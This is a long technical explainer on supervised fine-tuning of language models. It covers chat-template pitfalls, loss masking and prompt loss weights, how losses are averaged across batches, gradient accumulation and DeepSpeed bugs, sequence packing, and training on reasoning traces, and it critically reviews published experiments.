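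Templates can also change the history in less obvious ways. Qwen3's template inserts an empty reasoning block before an answer that has no reasoning trace, but only while that answer is the last one. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* shows that the block disappears once a tool result follows. *Agentic RL* (2026) tested templates from 19 model families for this kind of change and found it only in Qwen3's, where editing one line fixes it. The test covers only added tool results, so a template that passes can still delete reasoning when the user writes again.

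If the loss includes the empty reasoning block, the model learns to leave its reasoning empty. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) provides a tool that masks the block to prevent this.

### Reversing the mask

The mask also determines which speaker the model learns to imitate. If the user's words count toward the loss in the example and the assistant's don't, the same 41 tokens train a model to ask about capitals. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used this to build a simulated user in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, on about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models.

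To train a simulated user, the researchers computed the loss on the user's messages and their end-of-turn tokens. They replaced the system message with a summary of what the user wanted. They also added a final user turn consisting of a new special token marking the end of the conversation, because the model has to learn when to end a conversation as well as when to end a message. Perplexity on user messages in held-out conversations fell from 7.43 to 4.22.

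Suh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train small assistants in conversation with different simulated users. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the original assistant in 58 percent of comparisons. The assistant trained with an ordinary model prompted to play a user won 51 percent, no clear improvement. Prompting an assistant to imitate a user was therefore a poor substitute for training a simulator on real users' words. However, the fine-tuned simulator sometimes repeated its previous message, so the researchers' program had to detect this and sample again.

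### Finding faults

A reversed mask would be obvious as soon as someone tried the model. Most other faults are harder to notice because the training loss still falls normally.

| Fault | Likely sign in use | Sign in the token sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Different templates in training and use | Weaker answers, stray role markers | The prompt in use differs from the start of the training sequence |
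| Mask misses later answers | Good first answers, weaker later ones | Fewer counted stretches than assistant messages |
| Mask stays open after an answer | The model writes the user's next message | User text counts in the loss |
| Truncation removes end tokens | Long answers don't stop | The last counted token is ordinary text |
| Doubled start token | Often none | The same token appears twice at the beginning |

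A sequence can get two start tokens if the template writes one and the tokenizer adds another. Truncation is easy to miss because it affects only long examples, so the model may still stop correctly after short answers. Version 1.12 of TRL, the Hugging Face library that contains the SFT Trainer, cuts off examples after 1,024 tokens by default. JetBrains dropped over-long examples instead of truncating them.

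The end token can go wrong in two other ways. First, some base models, including Qwen's, come with a chat template whose end-of-turn token differs from the end token in the tokenizer's settings. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hugging Face tells users to set the end token explicitly so that responses terminate correctly. Second, if a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the end token for padding. A custom script that masks every token whose ID matches the padding token's would then mask the real end tokens too.

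TRL's defaults also depend on the format of the data. If each example has a separate prompt and completion, only the completion counts toward the loss. If each example is a list of messages, everything counts, including the user's words, unless the developer sets `assistant_only_loss=True`. With this setting, the software finds the assistant's tokens using a pair of keywords that surround the assistant's text in the template and add nothing to the text itself. For common model families, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, TRL substitutes a template that includes these keywords. For other models, developers must check that the template has them. A Hugging Face forum thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, reports that the setting did not work for models that accept images, such as Qwen3.5, even with text-only data.

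The most reliable check is to print one example exactly as the trainer receives it:

```python
batch = next(iter(trainer.get_train_dataloader()))
ids = batch["input_ids"][0].tolist()
labels = batch["labels"][0].tolist()
for i, (token, label) in enumerate(zip(ids, labels)):
    mark = "counted" if label != -100 else "-"
    print(i, repr(tokenizer.decode([token])), mark)
```

For the conversation about capitals, the output should show one start token and two counted stretches, one from "Lima" to its end token and one from "Santiago" to its end token. If only the last answer counts, there should be one stretch. Printing a long example as well is useful because a short one won't show whether truncation works correctly.

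The printout can't show whether the template used in training matches the one used when the finished model runs. You can test this by removing the last answer from the conversation, building the prompt with the software that will run the model, and comparing the prompt's token numbers with those in the training sequence. In the example, the first 37 should be identical. Comparing the decoded text is not enough because, as *Agentic RL* explains, different token sequences can decode to the same text. For a reasoning model, comparing token numbers also reveals any earlier reasoning trace that the template deletes when the model runs but the training sequence still contains.

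## Whether the prompt should count in the loss

The usual rule gives every prompt token a weight of 0 in the loss and every response token a weight of 1. JetBrains and NVIDIA followed it for the models compared earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the model needs to learn to answer questions, so gradient from predicting them is wasted, and that training on prompts can make the model memorise them. *LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds that masking the prompt reduces overfitting and forgetting.

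Other researchers have found that counting the prompt sometimes gives a better model, and they also attribute this to less overfitting. The experiments disagree partly because their datasets had very different shapes and sizes.

### The Peru example with a mask

When all seven tokens of the Peru example count in the loss, the four prompt tokens contribute 7.60 of the total 8.85, or 86 percent. The pushes on the correct tokens' logits add up to 3.15 for the prompt and 0.90 for the response, so more than three quarters of the total push trains the model to predict the question.

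With the prompt masked, the mean loss falls from 1.26 to 0.415, although the model and its probabilities are the same. Developers can compare runs that used different masks by measuring each model's loss on the response tokens alone. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) reports its evaluation loss this way. Different masks can also distort comparisons between datasets. *MathShikkha* (2026) compares training on worked solutions to mathematics problems in Bangla with training on the answers alone. It uses the same mask for both so that a difference in masking can't be mistaken for an effect of the solutions.

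A developer can also choose something between the two extremes. The prompt loss weight $w$ multiplies the NLL of each prompt token, so before averaging the loss is

$$L(w) = w \sum_{t \in \text{prompt}} \ell_t + \sum_{t \in \text{response}} \ell_t.$$

A prompt weight of 0 gives the conditional loss described earlier, and a weight of 1 gives the joint loss. In the Peru example, a weight of 0.1 reduces the prompt's share of the loss from 86 to 38 percent, and a weight of 0.01 reduces it to 6 percent. Labeling a token −100 removes it from the loss entirely, so a fractional weight needs a custom loss function.

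### Short responses and small datasets

In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a prompt weight of 1, which they call instruction modelling. Their loss counts the prompt and the response but not the template's special tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets, once with this loss and once with the prompt masked. They measured the average score on 18 standard tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0, in which a judge model compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model.

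| Dataset | Examples | Prompt length ÷ response length | 18 tasks, masked → counted | AlpacaEval, masked → counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 0.09 | 48.8 → 49.6 | 33.1 → 32.9 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 0.64 | 46.6 → 49.0 | 13.4 → 15.1 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 0.57 | 45.3 → 47.5 | 16.3 → 19.5 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 0.30 | 45.5 → 48.0 | 21.5 → 30.8 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.9 | 48.2 → 48.7 | 5.1 → 10.1 |
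| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 26.3 | 47.2 → 47.8 | 4.4 → 9.8 |
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 3.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 | 36.2 → 44.2 |

Counting the prompt raised 13 of these 14 scores. On the 18 tasks, though, it mostly limited the damage from fine-tuning. The base model scored 49.3 on them, and fine-tuning with the prompt masked lowered that score for every training dataset. With the prompt counted, only the LIMA model scored above the base model.

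Shi and colleagues conclude that instruction modelling helps most when prompts are long and responses short, or when there are few examples. The table supports the first condition only in part. AlpacaEval scores roughly doubled on the two datasets with the longest prompts relative to their responses, but from very low starting points. The largest gain in points came from Dolly 9k, whose prompts are shorter than its responses, and the three Alpagasus datasets also had the largest gains on the 18 tasks. The team tested the second condition in a more controlled way, by drawing samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from one large collection, Tülu V2, and keeping prompts about ten times as long as responses. The gain on AlpacaEval grew as the samples got smaller.

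Yu and colleagues found that masking the prompt helped substantially when the dataset was large. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with packing, which places several examples in one training sequence. With 10,000 examples, masking hardly changed the average score on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests, which went from 47.95 to 48.34. With 1.6 million examples, the average was 47.14 without masking, no higher than with 10,000, and 53.80 with masking. Masking also raised the larger-dataset model's win rate on a set of difficult user requests from 3.9 to 8.8 percent.

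Those two datasets differed in source as well as size. The unmasked loss also covered the template tokens, which Shi and colleagues had excluded. Yu and colleagues suspect that some of their weaker models overfitted to the template, so some of the benefit may come from masking the template rather than the users' words.

Practitioners have used small prompt weights for longer than researchers have studied them. OpenAI's fine-tuning service once had a prompt loss weight with a default of 0.01, which the company said could stabilise training on short responses. OpenAI removed the setting in January 2024. That month, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) published a test of ten weights from 0 to 1 in *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?* They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and Llama 2 models on three versions of the Alpaca dataset, 60 runs in all. In two versions, responses were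 about three and eight times as long as prompts, and the weight had no clear effect. In the third, responses were about a twelfth as long as prompts, and scores rose and then fell as the weight increased. The fitted curve peaked at 0.24.

That peak is a compromise, because the best weight differs between tests. On four multiple-choice and short-answer tests, the best weight was between 0.01 and 0.1, and the gain was under two percentage points. On the two tests of long answers, scores kept rising towards a weight of 1, with gains of around 20 points. A developer who cares about only one kind of task would do better with a weight other than 0.24.

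The way the researchers made the short dataset probably explains the 20 points. They reversed ordinary examples, so that the prompt contained an answer and the model had to write the question. Counting such a prompt in the loss trains the model to write full answers, which the tests of long answers measure. A dataset of contracts labelled "valid" or "invalid" has no such answers in its prompts, so the same benefit is unlikely there. The researchers repeated the experiment on two more datasets, but reversed those in the same way.

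### Searching for the best weights

In the largest experiment, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) varied the weights on both the prompt and the response, which *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* calls weighted instruction tuning. They fine-tuned five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets: LIMA, 52,000 examples from Alpaca-Cleaned, and 150,000 from Tülu v2. Each weight could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Excluding the case where both weights are zero, this gives 35 settings for each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, or 525 fine-tuned models.

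Each model's score was its average on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation. The standard setting, with weights of 0 and 1, did not have the highest average in any of the 15 combinations. The best setting beat it by 6.55 percent on average.

Both results are weaker than they sound. If all 35 settings were equally good and chance decided each winner, the standard setting would win none of 15 contests about 65 percent of the time. The researchers also chose the best setting using the same five tests on which they report its advantage. Each setting had only one run per combination, so the highest score is likely to reflect luck as well as quality. If the settings were equally good and luck moved each average score by about half a point (one standard deviation), the best of 35 would beat the standard setting by about one point, or about 2 percent on a score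 of 45.

One of the printed percentages is also wrong. For Gemma 2 2B on Alpaca-Cleaned, the score rises from 48.85 to 50.87. That is a gain of 4.1 percent, but the paper gives 1.04 percent, and the published journal version repeats the mistake. These are the gains recomputed from the scores:

| Base model | LIMA | Alpaca-Cleaned | Tülu v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.8% | 10.5% |
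| Gemma 2 2B | 2.1% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.3% | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 13.8% | 15.9% |

The corrected mean is 6.8 percent, but the median is 2.6 percent. Nine of the 15 gains are below 5 percent, where luck and selection could account for much of the difference. The other six are above 10 percent (3 to 11 points), and selection alone probably can't explain them. Some standard runs may have gone unusually badly, and repeating them with different random seeds would show whether they did.

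Some of the winning settings exclude the prompt from the loss. For Mistral 7B on Tülu v2, for example, the best prompt weight was 0, so the winning loss was the standard one multiplied by a constant. Multiplying the loss by a constant acts like changing the learning rate with simple optimisers and has almost no effect with adaptive ones such as Adam. The 35 settings contain only 21 different ratios between the two weights, so many of them differ from another setting only by a constant factor.

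A second stage of the same experiment gives a fairer estimate. The team trained all 525 models further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. After DPO, the loss weights that had scored best before it had an average advantage of 2.44 percent over the standard setting, compared with 8.01 percent when the team picked the best weights again. DPO may change which weights are best, but a difference this large suggests that much of the headline gain comes from choosing the weights after seeing the scores.

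The grid also included training on prompts alone, with a response weight of 0. On Tülu v2, this improved on the base model in every test except AlpacaEval. On the two smaller datasets, it mainly improved the ability to follow precise instructions. Hewitt and colleagues found that training on responses alone also makes a model follow instructions.

Chatterjee and colleagues looked for features of a dataset that predict the best prompt weight. The best weight tended to be higher where responses were long relative to prompts, the opposite of what the two earlier papers would suggest. But this is a rank correlation of 0.5 across three datasets, with one neighbouring pair out of order, which is far too little evidence to overturn the earlier pattern.

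### Less overfitting, or more training text?

Counting the prompt might help for two main reasons. The first is regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training examples too closely. In one classification task in the *Locking Pretrained Weights* paper, the masked loss covers only about two tokens per example, the label and the end marker. A large model can memorise such short targets very quickly. Prompt tokens give the same weights something else to fit, which may slow the memorisation.

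Shi and colleagues found signs of this when they measured both kinds of model on response tokens only. Of the models trained on LIMA, the one with the prompt in its loss had a higher loss on the training responses (1.45 against 1.37) and a lower loss on responses from a different dataset (1.17 against 1.32). On all seven datasets, including the prompt also made answers to training prompts less similar to the reference answers, but the drop was slight on most of them, so the models still memorised a great deal.

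The results of Huerta-Enochian and Ko suggest that small and large prompt loss weights work differently. Small weights kept the fine-tuned model closer to the base model, but it still memorised most of the training responses. Memorisation fell only when the weight rose above about 0.1. Small weights did not make training more stable, although OpenAI had given stability as the reason for the setting.

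Other forms of regularisation might serve the same purpose as prompt loss. Shi and colleagues added a penalty on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the base model. On LIMA, a strong penalty kept the score on the 18 tasks close to the base model's, but the win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval dropped from 2.58 to 0.06 percent. Weaker penalties had little effect on either score. Huerta-Enochian and Ko compared prompt loss with four regularisers, including weight decay and dropout. Prompt loss came first when they rescaled the scores on each test so that the worst was 0 and the best was 1. In a plain average of the original scores, it was level with or slightly behind the best alternative, so their claim that it can't be replaced depends on the rescaling.

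The second explanation is that prompts are more text from the domain. Counting them works like a small amount of continued pre-training, which should help most where the base model knows the domain poorly. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, tested prompt masking in such a case. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic mathematics problems in nine languages and tested the model on 250 questions in each of seven languages. Average accuracy was 39.4 percent when the prompt counted and 38.7 percent when it did not.

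The results by language roughly fit this explanation. Counting the prompt helped in Yoruba, Swahili and Zulu, made little difference in Igbo and Hausa, and hurt in English and French, which the model already knew well. But the overall difference is 12 correct answers out of 1,750, with one run for each loss. Even the two-point gap on the five African languages is about the size of the expected sampling error. Counting the prompt also trains the model on any faults in the prompt. When the team checked 100 of their synthetic problems, they found unnatural phrasing, wrong words and grammatical errors.

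Chatterjee and colleagues found that, in most of the models they examined, standard fine-tuning barely changed the probability of the training responses but lowered the probability of the prompts. They suggest that the drop in prompt probability makes a model worse at understanding instructions. They did not test this directly, and a model can understand a question without being able to predict its wording.

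Both explanations are compatible with the finding that masking the prompts helped on 1.6 million examples. A model is less likely to memorise responses when there are so many of them. If the prompts are mostly ordinary English, a base model also has little to learn from them, yet without masking they account for a large share of every update.

### Choosing a weight

Masking is the best default, and the case for testing something else depends on the dataset:

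| Responses | Up to about 15,000 examples | Hundreds of thousands or more |
|---|---|---|
| Much shorter than the prompts | Compare 0, a small weight and 1 | Mask the prompt |
| Short, but similar to the prompts or longer | Compare 0 and 1 | Mask the prompt |
| Long, such as several paragraphs | Mask the prompt | Mask the prompt |

The boundaries are rough, and for sizes in between, masking is safer unless there is time for extra runs. The evidence is thinnest for large datasets with very short responses. All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and newer base models are often pre-trained on instruction data, which could make the prompt less useful as extra training text. Preference training after SFT may also remove part of any gain.

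A reasonable starting value for the small weight on prompt tokens is the average response length divided by the average prompt length. This gives the prompt and response equal shares of the total loss if their tokens have similar losses. For Less MMLU Chat, where prompts are 26 times as long as responses, the weight would be about 0.04. In the Peru example, the prompt tokens are harder to predict, so equal shares require a weight of 0.16 instead of the 0.75 given by the length ratio.

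Whatever weight the prompt gets, the loss should exclude its template tokens and any system message that is identical in every example. Private details and text full of errors should also have a weight of 0, since a model trained on them may reproduce them. A later section covers tool outputs.

Developers who compare several prompt-loss weights should choose between them on one set of tasks and report results on another, training with at least two or three random seeds for each weight. If the difference between weights is no larger than the difference between seeds, they can keep masking the prompt.

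## Averaging the loss over long and short examples

A training batch usually holds many examples, and one response may be 100 times as long as another. The formula that combines their losses determines how much each response affects the update. Developers sometimes change this formula unknowingly when they adjust a setting meant only to save memory.

### Three ways to combine token losses

Suppose a batch has $B$ examples, example $i$ has $n_i$ counted tokens, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the NLL of its $t$-th counted token. The token mean averages over all counted tokens in the batch. The example mean averages within each example first and then over examples. The sum loss adds everything up without dividing:

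$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_i \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_t \ell_{i,t}, \qquad L_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}.$$

A batch might contain two responses. One has 10 tokens with a loss of 2.0 each, and the other has 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.5 each, so their total losses are 20 and 500.

| | Loss | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response | Short response's share of the loss |
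|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 0.51 | 1/1,010 | 1/1,010 | 4% |
| Example mean | 1.25 | 1/20 | 1/2,000 | 80% |
| Sum loss | 520 | 1 | 1 | 4% |

Under the example mean, each token in the short response has 100 times the weight of a token in the long one. The model's predictions are the same in all three rows, so loss curves from runs that average the loss differently are not comparable.

Papers disagree about which formula is standard. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sums the token losses in each response and averages these totals over examples. With a fixed number of examples per batch, this is the sum loss divided by a constant. *LIONs*, the 2024 study of prompt masking and packing, divides each response's loss by its length, as the example mean does.

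The example mean also favours short answers. Minimising NLL pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data, but this holds for the NLL of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. If $q(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of responses in the data and $|y|$ is the length of a response, dividing by length moves the minimum to

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \frac{q(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

If half the responses to a prompt have 10 tokens and half have 1,000, a model minimizes the example-mean loss by giving the short ones a combined probability of 0.99. Most datasets have only one response per prompt, so this bias toward short responses has to act through similar prompts and is probably much weaker. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), a report on a model that fills in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, also warns that the example mean encourages brevity, but gives no figures.

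The token mean follows the data's frequencies only approximately, because its divisor changes from batch to batch. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) points out, for speech models, that tokens get more weight in batches with fewer targets. The effect is small when batches are large and well mixed, but it grows when software groups examples of similar length, because tokens in the batches of short examples then get extra weight. Dividing every batch by the same constant removes the difference.

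### When splitting a batch changes the loss

A large batch may not fit in a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation solves this by processing the batch in parts, adding up the gradients and updating the weights once at the end. In Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, for instance, four parts of 8 examples give an effective batch of 32. The update should match the one from processing all 32 together.

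The result will differ if the software takes the token mean of each part and then averages the parts. With the two responses above in separate parts, the means are 2.0 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, which is the example mean rather than the token mean of 0.51 that the developer wanted. When each part holds several examples, the result lies between the two formulas. The same error occurs when several GPUs each average their own tokens before combining gradients.

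Widely used libraries had this error until October 2024, although a researcher had noticed it in 2021. Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) describes a test with a batch of 16 examples, split into parts of different sizes. The training loss rose with the number of parts. When the developers removed the divisor from the loss, all the curves matched, which showed that the divisor was the cause.

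Unsloth also offers a proof that splitting always raises the loss, but the proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss regardless of length. If the short response had a loss of 0.5 per token and the long one 2.0, the token mean would be 1.99 and the faulty average would still be 1.25, so the same error can also make the loss look too low.

The correction is to count the tokens in all parts before computing any gradient. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) announced this change to its Transformers library a day after Unsloth's post. In outline, the corrected calculation is:

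```python
counted = sum((part["labels"][:, 1:] != -100).sum() for part in parts)
for part in parts:
    loss = token_losses(part).sum() / counted
    loss.backward()
```

The first label is left out because no position predicts it. In the two-response example, the parts now contribute 20/1,010 and 500/1,010, which add up to 0.51.

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that the developers of the open Tülu 3 models got worse scores from models trained with their own code than from models trained elsewhere, largely because of this error. They fixed it differently, by switching to the sum loss, which is 520 however the batch is split. After trying several learning rates, they found that the sum loss with a rate of 0.000005 worked best. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that their training framework still used the sum loss by default a year later.

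A drawback of the sum loss is that gradients grow with the number of tokens. *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports gradient norms, or overall gradient sizes, of around 100,000 when training on long sequences. The Adam optimiser largely cancels a constant factor in the gradients, but many training programs also clip gradients, shrinking any whose norm exceeds a limit. This limit is often 1.0, as in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model. If every gradient is far above the limit, clipping makes them all the same size. A batch with twice as many counted tokens then has no more influence than any other, so the sum loss no longer has an advantage over a token mean computed for each batch.

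### Bugs that weakened published baselines

Errors like these can distort research as well as individual training runs. Several papers had reported that mixed-policy methods, which combine SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) in a single stage, beat the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that some of those comparisons used SFT models trained with faulty software.

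One fault was the averaging error, still present in the training frameworks OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory in April 2026. The other was in DeepSpeed, a library that both frameworks and TRL can use. DeepSpeed can save GPU memory by keeping the optimiser in the computer's main memory. From September 2024, a bug in this feature passed on only the gradients from the first part of each batch, so with eight parts per batch, seven eighths of the data had no effect on the weights.

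To measure each bug's effect, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. They ran each version three times and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests and one test of general knowledge.

| Training software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF, averaging corrected | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF, DeepSpeed corrected | 53.4 |
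| OpenRLHF, both corrected | 54.0 |
| verl, a framework that does not use DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The DeepSpeed bug accounts for most of the lost points. Correcting the averaging added 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 points after the DeepSpeed fix, which is similar to the variation between runs. Correcting it also made the training loss fluctuate less. All the responses here were long, at about 4,200 tokens on average, so the averaging error might do more harm on a dataset that mixes one-word answers with long traces.

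With corrected software, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, while the best score reported for a mixed-policy method was 53.2. With Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores on a smaller set of tests were 43.7 and 21.5. By the paper's formula, the model that scored 57.0 took about twice as much computation as LUFFY, one of the mixed-policy methods, because of its full RL stage. A version with a tenth as many RL updates took about half of LUFFY's computation and still scored 55.6.

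The bugs do not explain every comparison. SRFT, the method that scored 53.2, had a weak SFT baseline because its developers trained that baseline with a learning rate ten times lower. SRFT also kept the best reported average on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 against 59.9. For two other methods, Limozin and colleagues could not confirm which SFT settings the original researchers had used. They also did not test whether a mixed-policy stage would help after a correct SFT stage.

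Developers can test for both bugs by processing the same batch once as a whole and once in parts, starting from the same weights. The loss and the norm of the gradient that reaches the optimiser should match, apart from rounding. Checking the loss alone would miss the DeepSpeed bug, which discards gradients after the software has computed the loss correctly.

### Packing several examples into one sequence

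Padding short examples wastes computation. Packing avoids this by placing several examples one after another in a sequence of fixed length. Yao and colleagues measured the savings on the Tülu 3 dataset:

| Maximum sequence length | GPU-days, random batches | GPU-days, packing |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| 32,000 tokens | 16.7 | 4.4 |
| 128,000 tokens | 38.0 | 5.2 |

At the shortest length, about 42 percent of each random batch was padding. At the two longer lengths, each GPU held only one example at a time, so there was no padding, but GPUs with short examples had to wait for the GPU with the longest example to finish.

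Packed examples are unrelated, so the model should not be able to attend to one while predicting another. Suppose a response about gravity comes just before "Name Peru's capital". With an ordinary causal mask, the model could use the text about gravity to predict "Lima", but that text won't be there when a user asks the question. If the earlier example contained the same question, the model could copy "Lima" from it.

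The attention mask therefore has to block attention between examples. Position $i$ may use position $j$ only if $j \leq i$ and both belong to the same example. Position numbers normally restart at the beginning of each example too. Blocking also saves work if the software skips the blocked pairs. Four examples of 1,000 tokens have 4 million pairs of positions within examples, compared with 16 million in the whole 4,000-token sequence. (The causal mask removes about half of each total.)

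The loss mask should also exclude the first token of each example in a packed sequence, because the model has no way to predict it from the previous example. Its label should be −100 even if prompts otherwise count in the loss. A good test of the packing setup is to compute an example's token losses both alone and inside a packed sequence. They should match apart from rounding.

Packing does not remove the averaging error. In pre-training, every token in a full sequence counts, so each sequence's loss is divided by the same number. When SFT counts only response tokens, one 8,000-token sequence might contain 500 of them and another 7,000. If the software averages each sequence separately, a response token in the first counts 14 times as much as one in the second. To compute the example mean, the software must also keep track of where each example begins and ends, or it will average over packed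 sequences instead of examples.

Evidence that packing improves the model itself is weak. In *LIONs*, Yu and colleagues repeated their masked run on 10,000 examples with padding instead of packing, and the average score fell from 48.3 to 43.6. But their dataset figures imply that examples average about 8,000 tokens, and the padded run cut each one off at 2,048. The packed run may have done better because it trained on text that the padded run discarded.

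### What developers chose

Projects that need long outputs have tended to choose the token mean. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added 6,000 long responses to 180,000 ordinary chat examples to train models to write more than 10,000 words at a time. They used the token mean because the example mean gave each token of the long responses much less weight and produced worse results on long writing tasks. They did not publish scores for this comparison.

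Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions and a small set of questions about long documents, changing only how they averaged the loss. They published scores on Ruler, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long input, here of 128,000 tokens.

| Loss | General tests | Ruler | LongCite | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum loss | 56.7 | 65.2 | 70.5 | 42.5 |
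| Example mean | 55.5 | 46.1 | 70.3 | 42.9 |
| Token mean | 56.6 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 41.6 |
| Sum divided by average token count | 58.2 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 43.1 |

The last row is the method Yao and colleagues propose. Each GPU divides its total loss by the product of its number of examples and the average number of counted tokens per example in the whole batch. If all GPUs hold the same number of examples, averaging their results gives exactly the token mean over the whole batch. The formula for the "Token mean" row uses only the tokens in the local batch, so it probably contains the error described above. The experiment may therefore show the benefit of computing the token mean correctly.

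NVIDIA found that a single stage of SFT made Nemotron 3 Super markedly worse at tasks with long inputs and short outputs. If a batch contains a 20,000-token reasoning trace and a 20-token answer about a long report, the token mean gives the answer only 0.1 percent of the weight. NVIDIA therefore used the token mean in a first stage, to teach reasoning, and the example mean in a second. It reports that the second stage restored performance on these tasks and preserved the reasoning. But that stage also introduced inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, and NVIDIA gives no scores that separate the effects of the two changes.

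These results seem to conflict, since Ruler also has long inputs and short answers, and the example mean did worst on it. The datasets may explain the difference. Both formulas weight examples by response length, regardless of input length. In NVIDIA's data, long reasoning traces competed with the short-output tasks. In the data that Yao and colleagues used, answers about long documents may have been longer than typical responses, in which case the example mean would have reduced their influence.

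Some developers compromise between the token mean and the example mean. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report on a model for text and images, gives a formula that weights each example's mean loss by $n_i^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 1$ gives the token mean and $\alpha = 0$ the example mean. The developers used $\alpha = 1$ for shorter sequences and $\alpha = 1/2$ for sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. In the two-response example, $\alpha = 1/2$ gives a loss of 0.64, and each token of the short response weighs 10 times as much as a token of the long one. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* also uses square-root weights.

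The token mean over the whole batch is the best default because it stays close to the data's own frequencies and preserves the influence of long responses. The example mean suits datasets in which a short answer matters as much as a long one. *MusTBench* (2026), for instance, uses it to train on questions about music whose answers range from a single letter to a full description. If short-answer tasks suffer, a developer can also add more examples of them, which raises their weight without changing the loss. None of these formulas changes the balance within a single example, where a long reasoning trace can outweigh a short final answer.

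## Training on reasoning traces

In an SFT example with reasoning, the response consists of a trace $r$ followed by an answer $a$, usually with an opening tag before the trace and a closing tag after it. The standard loss counts every token of both. By the chain rule, it splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(r, a \mid x) = -\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(a \mid x, r).$$

The first part trains the model to write the trace, and the second trains it to give the answer after reading the trace. Neither is the probability of a correct answer in use, because the model will then write a trace of its own. That probability is a sum over all the traces it might write:

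$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

Researchers judge models trained on reasoning traces by sampling complete responses and checking the answers, because a model can give an example's trace a tiny probability and still answer correctly nearly every time using different reasoning. It can also predict the example's trace well but answer incorrectly after generating a trace of its own.

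### Where the traces come from

People seldom write out their full reasoning, and paying them to do so is expensive. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues avoided this expense with STaR, which trains a model on its own successful attempts. The model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. When the model fails, it gets the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program then removes the hint from the training example. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the collected traces and repeated the cycle with the improved model. On a test of common-sense questions, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J scored 60.0 percent after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8 percent with STaR but no hints, and 72.5 percent with hints. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 percent.

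The other main source is a stronger model, called the teacher, and training a student model on its outputs is called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, of which about 600,000 contained reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. The same base model solved 47.0 percent when trained directly with reinforcement learning instead.

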